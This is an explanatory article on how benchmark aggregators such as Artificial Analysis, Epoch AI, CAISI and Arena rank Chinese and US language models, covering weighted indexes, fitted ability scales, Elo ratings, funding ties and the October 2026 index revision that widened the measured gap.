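# How independent rankings compare Chinese and US language models, and how far to trust them

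## What a model ranking is built from, and who publishes the rankings

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Researchers compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks (items) with a scoring rule. Dozens of benchmarks are in use, and a model that leads on one often trails on another. Several organisations, called aggregators, therefore combine each model's results from many benchmarks into one number, called an index. Journalists, investors and governments use these indexes to say how far Chinese models are behind American ones.

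Estimates published in 2026 of the gap between Chinese and US language models ranged from almost nothing to most of a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, described the gap as "effectively closed". In May CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier (the most capable publicly released models). Early in October analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited alongside Stanford's assessment. Three weeks later the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a gap of 12 points.

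The publishers measure the gap in different units. Stanford reports a 2.7% difference between ratings based on public votes. Bloomberg's 3% is a ratio of two test scores, Artificial Analysis counts points on a 100-point index, and CAISI counts months. They also compare different groups of models. Artificial Analysis's 12 points separate the best model of any kind from the best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The best open-weight model in October was Chinese, but it could have come from any country.

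The choice of test can matter more than the unit. Bloomberg's figure is based on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the top model from the American company Anthropic scored 83.4, according to *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Later that month, Artificial Analysis scored a version of the same DeepSeek model at 32 and Anthropic's best model at 58.

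### From one item to one number

For example, one of the nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index is Terminal-Bench-Science. It has 70 tasks, each a piece of scientific research that a model must carry out by typing commands into a terminal. The evaluator writes the model's instructions, called a prompt. A program called a harness sends the model the prompt, gives it tools, enforces limits and collects its answer. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, the harness for this benchmark allows up to 1,000 steps per task and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds, unless the model has put it in the background.

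The evaluator also picks an effort setting, which controls how much the model may reason before it answers. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. A score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting, and rankings that use different settings for the same model are based on different tests.

The next step is grading the answers. Terminal-Bench-Science does this with a program that runs a set of tests for each task, and an answer counts only if it passes all of them. Questions with a short correct answer need an answer key. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, a second language model decides whether each answer matches the key. When a task has no single correct answer, a judging model applies a written list of criteria or picks the better of two pieces of work. Artificial Analysis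 uses panels of three judging models for AA-Briefcase, its test of office projects, to limit any judge's bias towards its own model family. The judges all come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so no Chinese family has a judge on the panels. It is unclear whether this puts Chinese models at a disadvantage.

Grading against an answer key can also produce misleading scores. The research group Epoch AI ran the Chinese model Yi-34B-Chat 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each. The model averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it often failed to put its answer in the required form and the grading program gave it no credit for those questions.

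The usual benchmark score is pass@1, the share of items that a model gets right on the first attempt. A model's answers can vary, so evaluators often run the whole benchmark several times (each run is called a repeat) and average the results. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 items and three repeats, so each model makes 210 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, or about 124 successful attempts.

The last step is to combine the benchmark scores into one index. Artificial Analysis gives this benchmark a 15% weight. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on it, which contributes nearly 9 of the model's 58 index points. The best open-weight entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 34% and gets about 5 points from it. Almost a third of the 12-point gap between the two models' index scores comes from this benchmark's 70 tasks. Solving one more task in all three repeats would raise a model's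 index score by 0.2 points.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *AIME 2025*, a set of competition mathematics problems, was saturated by the start of 2026. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported scores of 96.88% for GPT-5.2 and 96.68% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview when the aggregator dropped the test. Keeping a saturated benchmark in an index shrinks the gap between strong models, and removing easy items widens it. Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2 because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 points on the remaining 40. If both models also solve all of the easy 30, their gap on the full set is about 15 points. Both figures are correct, so a reader's impression of how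 far apart the models are depends on which one they see.

### Three ways of pooling

The simplest method is a weighted average. The aggregator multiplies each benchmark score by a weight and adds up the products, as in the example above. Anyone with the scores and the weights can check the sum. But the weights are a judgement about what matters, and the method has no natural way to handle a model that has no score on one of the benchmarks.

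Both alternatives use the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At x = 0 the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as x grows. The curve is easiest to understand through odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so that a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. If a probability equals σ(x), the odds equal e^x, so adding a fixed amount to x always multiplies the odds by the same factor. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds. If one model solves an item half the time, at odds of 1 to 1, a model 200 points stronger has odds of 3 to 1 and solves it 75% of the time. If the first model solves an easier item 90% of the time, at odds of 9 to 1, the stronger model has odds of 27 to 1 and solves it about 96% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore raises the success rate by 25 percentage points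 on the first item and about 6 on the second.

A fitted ability scale applies this curve to test results. CAISI gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each item j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the item with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. The technique comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, and it can place two students on one scale even when they took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar method to whole benchmarks instead of single items, and Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index on it. That index draws on 41 benchmarks, and a model needs scores on at least four of them to be included, according to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*. This flexibility depends on the assumption that one number can represent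 a model's ability across very different tasks. The numbers on the scale are a convention, and Epoch AI set its own so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Head-to-head ratings compare models directly, so they don't need items of known difficulty. On Arena, a public website, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The chance that model A beats model B is again σ of a difference, with the opponent's rating in place of the exam question's difficulty. This is the Elo method used in chess. Arena's ratings measure which answers people prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer. A ranking can also combine methods. Artificial Analysis computes Elo ratings from its judging models' verdicts on office work, rescales them and includes them in its weighted average.

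### Who runs the rankings, and who pays

No model developer owns Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI, CAISI or Arena. Money from developers does reach three of the four.

Artificial Analysis is a San Francisco company that Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started as a side project. Hill-Smith said in *Artificial Analysis* (2026), an episode of the Latent Space podcast, that the company runs its own tests because developers had prompted their own models in whatever way raised their scores. Google, he said, had once given 32 worked examples per topic to Gemini 1.0 Ultra to get a better score than GPT-4. The company earns its money from business subscriptions and private benchmarking, some of it for AI companies. The founders say nobody pays to appear in the public ranking. They also rerun tests from accounts under other names, to catch developers that give the tester a better model than the public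 gets.

These precautions against manipulation are sensible, but Artificial Analysis still has a commercial interest in good relations with the developers. The account of the precautions also comes from its founders, in conversation with Shawn Wang, whom Artificial Analysis lists among its backers. Another backer is the AI researcher Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* disclosed his investment when it reported on the new version of the index.

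Epoch AI is a nonprofit. The largest gift listed on its *Our Funding* page is $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. On the same page, Epoch lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and discloses that it keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Two of these ties bear directly on its measurements. Google DeepMind funded the *Rosetta Stone* paper, and members of its safety team helped write it, although Epoch holds full rights over the index. OpenAI commissioned and paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Epoch acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not been clear enough about that relationship. Epoch says it considers whether it will have full editorial control before it takes on paid work, and it publishes much of its data and code, which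 lets outsiders check the results.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It does not sell rankings, but it works for one of the two countries being compared. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China, and NIST describes the centre as a key element in its efforts to advance "American leadership in AI". CAISI is also the government's main point of contact for American AI companies. These ties could give it a reason to favour US models, but CAISI reports that it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. Some of those benchmarks are unpublished, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests.

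Arena, formerly LMArena, is a company that raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). The public casts the votes, and only those cast without knowing the models' names count towards the official ranking. Developers are also Arena's customers. According to *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, investor research by Sacra, Arena has run more than 300 tests of models before their release, and any suspicion that it favours paying customers would damage its product. That gives Arena a reason to be fair, but it still has a conflict of interest.

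When 凤凰网 reported the 3% gap, it named the benchmark, LiveBench, but did not say who runs or funds it. China Daily reported the gap without mentioning LiveBench, so its readers could not have known that the figure came from two scores on a single leaderboard.

### Why comparisons between the two countries are harder

To test a closed American model, an evaluator normally buys access from the developer or its cloud partner and tests what customers get. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so any company with enough chips can host them using its own hardware and settings, and the evaluator has to decide whose copy to test. Artificial Analysis covers more than 100 companies that serve models. CAISI avoided the choice by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on rented cloud chips, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its configuration.

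The distinction between open and closed models also complicates the comparison. When Artificial Analysis announced its 12-point gap, Moonshot AI had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best model that people could already download scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points. Neither number is quite the gap between Chinese and US models, since a Chinese company can keep its best model closed.

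Release dates also complicate comparisons, because the gap between the countries changes in jumps. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) noted that the three leading open-weight models, all Chinese, had come out within a single week in April, which left the best of them 6 points behind GPT-5.5. Bloomberg's estimate of the gap fell from 15% early in the year to about 9% in May, and to 3% after one DeepSeek release in September. A figure from the week before a major Chinese launch can be quite different from one from the week after, even if the pace of progress in both countries has not changed.

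Coverage is also uneven. Epoch AI gives priority to leading releases from the main laboratories, and it takes many results from other people's leaderboards, where a given Chinese model may be missing. CAISI had to estimate one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's nine benchmark scores from a subset of the items. An aggregator's best Chinese score is the best among the Chinese models that somebody tested. Testing more models could only raise that score, so thin coverage of Chinese models tends to make China look further behind than it is.

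## A weighted average: the Artificial Analysis index and its October 2026 revision

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, called the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index the most popular benchmark for commenting on the gap between open and closed models (*Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, 2026). On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of the index with version 5. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the leader by 3 points under the old version and 12 under the new one. The models were largely the same, so the revision shows unusually clearly how much the gap depends on the tests.

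### The nine tests and their weights

Version 5 has four equally weighted categories, and each test makes up between 5% and 15% of the index. The last column of the table shows which tests are private, meaning their questions or answers are unpublished.

| Category | Test | Task | Items | Repeats | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects spread over several weeks | 91 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
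| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs in a terminal | 66 | 3 | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks in a terminal | 70 | 3 | 15% | No |
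| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | No |

AA-Omniscience supplies two scores. The share of correct answers has a weight of 10%, and the other 5% rewards models that decline to answer when they would otherwise get a question wrong. The index therefore has ten components. If sₖ is a model's score on component k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is the weight of that component, then

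Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀),

where the ten weights add up to 1. The gap between two models, A and B, follows directly:

Gap = 100 × [w₁(s₁ᴬ − s₁ᴮ) + w₂(s₂ᴬ − s₂ᴮ) + … + w₁₀(s₁₀ᴬ − s₁₀ᴮ)].

Each test's contribution to the gap between two models is its weight times the difference in their scores on that test, so anyone who knows the scores can work out how much of the gap comes from each test.

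The weights apply to whole tests, so a single item counts for more on a short test. A model that solves one more CritPt problem every time gains 0.25 index points, while one more HLE-Diamond question adds 0.01.

The percentages that go into the average also mean different things. On GDP.pdf, an answer counts only if it meets every criterion on a list, and the best model scored 33%. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but no credit if the model breaks one of the task's rules. When Artificial Analysis introduced this test in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit and completed every objective in 41.6% of the workflows. Either figure could have gone into the index, where the test has a weight of 5%. Using the partial-credit figure instead of the other raised GPT-6 Astra's index score by about 1.3 points.

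### How a rating becomes a percentage

AA-Briefcase produces a rating instead of a percentage. Judging models compare two models' work on the same task for the quality of its analysis and its presentation, and they also check each piece of work against a list of criteria. Artificial Analysis turns the results of those checks into simulated head-to-head matches and combines everything into one Elo-type rating. To fit the rating into the index, it calculates

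s = (Elo − 500) / 2000

and treats anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating in October, 1812. Its score is (1812 − 500) / 2000, or about 0.66, which adds 9.8 points to its index at a weight of 15%.

The company also chose the numbers 500 and 2000. With these values, a difference of 100 rating points is worth 0.75 index points. If the company divided by 1000 instead, the same difference would be worth 1.5 points, as though the test's weight had doubled. The company says it may adjust these numbers as models improve.

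A calculation like this needs a rating and a formula from the same version. In September the company changed how it fits the AA-Briefcase ratings, and the ratings shifted. The rating of 1812 dates from after that change, and Raschka (2026), who lists index scores in a gallery of model designs, gives the same formula for version 5.0. A total rebuilt from public ratings can still differ slightly from the official one, because the index uses the rating a model had when the company added the model, while the rating on the model's own page can keep changing.

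### What changed in October

Kimi K3.1 Pro became available on 23 October, four days before the revision. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on version 4.3.2 of the index (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) recorded the scores of its main competitors on the same day. Four of the models also appear in the version 5 results.

| Model | Version 4.3.2, 23 October | Version 5.0, 27 October | Change |
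|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 11 points behind it. Harder tests can't fully explain this, because Claude Opus 5.5 kept its score and GPT-6 Astra's rose. The new set of tests suited some models better than others. Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, also fell, from at least 42 points on version 4.3 in September to 32 on version 5.

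The revision dropped three tests: GDPval-AA (office tasks from 44 occupations), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents). It added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of questions, replaced the original Humanity's Last Exam, and the 40 hardest CritPt problems replaced the full CritPt test. The company also halved the weight of GDP.pdf and updated AA-Omniscience by removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and revising those that were ambiguous or wrong. The typical model's result on AA-Omniscience changed by less than a point. Private tests' share of the total weight rose from 45% to 60%, and FrontierCode accounts for the whole increase.

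The revision moved exactly half of the index's weight from old tests to new or rebuilt ones. AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AA-Omniscience kept their weights, and GDP.pdf kept 5 of its 10 percentage points. The change increased Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi by 9 index points. Since only half the weight moved, its average lead was roughly 18 percentage points larger on the new or rebuilt tests than on the old ones (9 ÷ 0.5).

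The revision is close to a natural experiment, since the models stayed the same while the tests changed. But the company changed several things at once. For example, models can now use a tool to run code during the CritPt test, so a model that uses such tools well may score higher even if its physics is no better.

The record suggests that the revision wasn't a reaction to a Chinese model nearly catching up four days earlier. In September, Artificial Analysis described version 4.3 as part of a gradual move to version 5, so the revision was under way before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. By 23 October, the company was already listing results for Terminal-Bench-Science and an earlier version of FrontierCode on its model pages.

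### Where the 12 points come from

The version 5 announcement gives Kimi's scores on four of the nine tests and Claude Opus 5.5's scores on three of those four. These three comparisons are enough to explain most of the gap.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
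| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 points or more |
| The other five tests together | 50% | – | – | about 1 point or less |

The first three tests have 35% of the weight and produce about 8.5 points of the 12-point gap, or 70%. The FrontierCode row is an inference. Artificial Analysis names DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the best open-weight model on that test, at 28%, and it counts Kimi as open-weight throughout the announcement, so Kimi can't have scored higher.

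That leaves very little of the gap for the five tests kept from version 4.3, which make up half of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are close to level on average across those tests. The published scores are rounded, so the remaining gap could be a little over 2 index points instead of 1, but not much more. The models' results still differ from test to test. Kimi had the best result of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, which makes up for some of what it loses on other tests.

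No single test accounts for the gap. If HLE-Diamond were removed and the other weights scaled up to compensate, the gap would be 9.9 points. Removing Terminal-Bench-Science instead would make it 9.7, and removing both would make it 6.9. Removing Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi leads, would raise it to at least 13.3.

The two Terminal-Bench tests use the same harness, give the model a terminal and require it to pass every check. Kimi leads on the first, which covers software, system administration and similar work, but trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 25 points on the second, which covers scientific research. Its weakness on the second is therefore unlikely to come from the harness or from a general difficulty with terminals.

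Observers disagree about what such a pattern means. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur's column on why US models have pulled ahead again, defends the revision. It argues that what counts is whether a model can do complex programming, work alone for long periods and solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and that its ability to answer knowledge questions matters less and less. On this view, the new tests exposed a gap that already existed.

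Lambert had offered a different explanation for such gaps in April. Companies now train their models heavily on simulated tasks with automatic feedback, known as practice environments. Lambert argued that Chinese laboratories will keep up on a test in the index if someone can build an environment that resembles it. By this account, a newly added test would show a wide gap at first because the Chinese laboratories have not yet trained their models on anything like it. Lambert also suspected that the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, but thought it naive to explain their success that way.

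The October results fit both accounts. Kimi does well on the tests that were already in the index and badly on the new ones, as expected if Lambert is right. But the new tests mostly cover difficult science and realistic programming, the abilities that 祁 says older tests missed. Results from later Chinese models could help show which explanation is better. If those models quickly catch up on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science but fall behind again whenever the index adds a test, practice is the better explanation.

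The shift towards private tests, whose answers models are less likely to have seen in training, explains at most part of the gap. Nearly 7 of the 12 points come from HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public.

### Objections to the index

The company chooses the weights by hand and has changed them repeatedly. In January 2026 each of the four categories had 25%. In June the company raised agent tasks to 34% and cut general knowledge to 18%. By September those two categories had 30% each, with 20% each for coding and science, and in October all four were back at 25%. The company also publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own mix of tests, so it evidently doesn't believe that one set of weights suits every purpose. The main index is mostly in English, and a model's ability in Chinese has almost no effect on its score.

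The index's weights are at least public, and a reader who cares mostly about programming can ignore the total and look at the coding tests. Raschka similarly calculates a separate score for each category. In early November the French model Mistral Large 4 scored 26 overall, with 41 for knowledge work, 19 for coding, 13 for science and 32 for general questions. Another model could have the same total with those four scores in reverse order.

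A weighted average also makes no adjustment for difficulty. Suppose one model gets 98% on an easy test and another gets 94%. The odds of success are 49 to 1 for the first model and about 16 to 1 for the second, so the first model's odds are three times as good. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% and Kimi 34%, the odds also differ by a factor of nearly three. The two advantages are similar when measured by odds, but if the tests have equal weight, the average treats one as a 4-point gap and the other as a 25-point gap. Replacing easy tests with moderately hard ones will therefore widen a gap in points even when the models have not changed.

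Supporters of the revision can argue the reverse, that saturated tests hide real differences. A weighted average alone cannot show whether 3 points or 12 points is closer to the "true" gap, because the size of a point depends on the tests.

The hard subset of CritPt leaves out the 30 problems that frontier models always solved, which may exaggerate Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi. If both models solve all 30, they would score about 78% and 69% on the full set of 70. That gap of 9 percentage points, compared with 16 on the hard subset, would add 0.9 points to the index gap instead of 1.6. This selection therefore probably adds no more than 0.7 points to the 12-point index gap. It could even have helped Kimi. If Opus solves all 30 but Kimi fails five or more, the gap on the full set is at least as large as on the hard subset.

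HLE-Diamond also includes 272 questions with an image, and models that cannot read images have to answer them from the text alone. Such a model could lose up to 2.7 index points for reasons unrelated to its knowledge or reasoning. This doesn't explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's low score, since that model accepts images, but it matters for text-only open-weight models.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. VentureBeat reported that the leading models scored 50 or below when version 4.0 appeared in January. By April, GPT-5.5 had reached 60 on the same version, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had reached 52. In September, an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36 on version 4.3. Putting both DeepSeek scores on one chart would wrongly suggest that the model had become 16 points worse. Raschka's gallery keeps the scores from each version in separate fields for this reason. Retesting models on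 a new version also takes time. On 2 November, 87 of the models in the gallery had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a score on version 5.0.

### What weights and test choice can do to a ranking

Some of these effects hold for any weighted average. If one model beats another on every test, it ranks higher whatever the weights are. If each model wins at least one test, either can rank higher under some set of weights, such as one that gives all the weight to a test it wins. Six models came first on at least one of the nine tests in version 5, so any of the six could lead the index under some choice of weights. One of them is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

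Calculating how far the weights would have to move to change a particular result is more useful than trying extreme weights. Moving weight from one test to another changes the gap between two models by the weight moved times the difference between their gaps on the two tests. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode and trails it by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from the first to the second would reduce Opus's lead in the index by 12.5% of 8 points, or 1 point, which is its entire lead. Kimi's 12-point deficit is much less sensitive to the weights. Even without HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together make up a quarter of the index, Kimi would still be about 7 points behind.

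A test's real influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. HLE-Diamond has 10% of the weight but accounts for 26% of the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi, because their scores on it are so far apart. An aggregator can try to correct for this by rescaling the tests so that their scores all have the same spread. But the spread depends on which models the aggregator tested, so adding a very weak model can change the rescaled gap between two strong ones.

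Ranking the models on each test and averaging their ranks has a similar weakness. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests out of three. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so A has the better average. Then models C and D are added. They lose to both A and B on the first two tests, but on the third they finish behind B and ahead of A. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, averaging 2, while B's are still 2, 2 and 1, averaging 1.67. B is now ahead, even though A's and B's test scores haven't changed.

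The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem was about elections, but it also applies with tests as the voters and models as the candidates. With three or more models, no rule that works for every possible set of rankings can meet all three of these conditions: a model that beats another on every test ranks above it overall, the order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two, and no single test always decides the result.

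This theorem does not apply to a weighted average of scores, because the average uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. But it has to assume that a percentage point on one test is worth a fixed number of points on another. If the tests and weights are fixed, adding a new model cannot reverse the order of two old ones. However, other models do affect the Artificial Analysis index. AA-Briefcase ratings come from comparisons between models, which is one reason to freeze each model's rating once it enters the index. The results of seven frontier models also determined which CritPt problems remained.

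### From October to December

祁 reported that by early December Claude Fable 5.2 led version 5.0.2 of the index with 65 points, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. Nearly all of the top ten models were from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none were Chinese. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was in 12th place with 47 points, and its gap to the leader had grown to 18 points.

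The extra 6 points mainly reflect progress by American companies, since the index still had the same nine tests and the three leading models were all newer than the October revision. The earlier jump from 3 to 12 came from the change of tests. Kimi's score rose by a point, perhaps because Artificial Analysis had regraded all models on CritPt in November. Moonshot AI also published the model's weights on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so there is no longer a separate, larger gap between the leader and the best downloadable model.

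The gap had also changed a lot before October. It was 6 points in April, on version 4.0. In early September, on version 4.3, two Claude and GPT models led with 53 points and the third-best open-weight model had 42, so the best open-weight model was at most 11 points behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the gap to 3 points. A chart of these figures would show China catching up and falling back within a few weeks, but it would mix two unrelated kinds of change.

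Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, with version 5, partly to deal with this problem. It follows models over time on one continuous scale. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a proprietary American model within 93 days. Artificial Analysis has thus described the same Chinese model as 12 points behind and as about three months behind. The two figures are compatible because the first compares Kimi with the best model available in October and the second with an older model it had already matched.

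## A fitted ability scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Artificial Analysis can average its nine tests because it runs all nine on every model it ranks. Most collections of benchmark results have many gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common. The index addresses both problems by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together.

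### The formula

For a model m and a benchmark b,

expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability, or ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and σ is the logistic curve. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which CAISI's formula doesn't include.

A benchmark's slope controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well only when their ECIs are close to 145.

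### Comparing two models that share no test

Suppose three models have taken two tests between them.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – |
| Model B | 75% | 25% |
| Model C | – | 50% |

A plain average gives all three models 50%. To place them on one scale, we can assume that both tests have a slope of 0.1, so about 11 extra points of capability triple the odds of success (ln 3 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 11).

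Model A scores 50% on test 1, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, and both are set at 130 in this example. Model B scores 75% on the same test, which is odds of 3 to 1 and places it 11 points higher, at 141. On test 2, B scores only 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, so that test's difficulty must be 11 points above B's capability, at 152. Model C scores 50% on test 2, so its capability is also 152. C is therefore 22 points ahead of A, even though they were never given the same test. The formula predicts that C would score 90% on test 1 and that A would score 10% on test 2.

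The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If a faulty setup cut B's score on test 2 to 10%, the calculation would treat test 2 as harder than it is, and C would rise to 163 even though its own score hadn't changed. The result also depends on the slopes. If test 2 really had a slope of 0.2, C would be at about 146.5. Four scores aren't enough to estimate the slopes as well as everything else, so a real fit needs many more scores linking models and tests. This is one reason for Epoch AI's four-benchmark minimum. Only scores between 10% and 90% count towards the minimum, but a model that qualifies keeps its scores outside that range too.

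### Fitting the scale and fixing its units

The original version of the index used least squares, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of one best value. Epoch AI reports the average of each model's range as its ECI, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not information about who made a model, when it came out or how much computing power went into it.

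The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If p is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise level at a score of 50%, the typical error is 2s√(p(1 − p)), which shrinks near 0% and 100%. The information a score carries about capability is then roughly proportional to α²p(1 − p)/s², so on a given benchmark, a score of 95% carries about a fifth as much information as a score of 50%. A saturated benchmark therefore automatically loses most of its influence on the strongest models' estimated capability, whereas Artificial Analysis has to remove it or change its weight by hand.

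Choosing the benchmarks still takes judgement. Epoch AI looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. If it added three more mathematics tests, mathematics would count for more, regardless of how the formula treated each test.

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

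This greatly affects how precise the index looks. In a dataset from mid-2026, Epoch AI still gave GPT-5 an interval, 147.3–156.3. The interval for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, was 144.4–153.0. In data from 1 September, Epoch AI listed GPT-5 without an interval, and o3's had shrunk to 145.3–148.5, though its estimate had hardly moved from 147.1. Most of the narrowing probably comes from treating GPT-5's position as known. That is reasonable for comparing o3 with GPT-5, but not for judging how well anyone knows o3's ability in general.

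### How far behind the index puts Chinese models

In the September data, the three highest-scoring models from each country have these scores. Epoch AI calculated the intervals by an older method, bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the benchmark scores and refits the index.

| Model | Country | Release in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
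| GPT-5.5 Pro | US | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 24 July | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 16 July | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | China | 2 August | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | China | 13 August | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |

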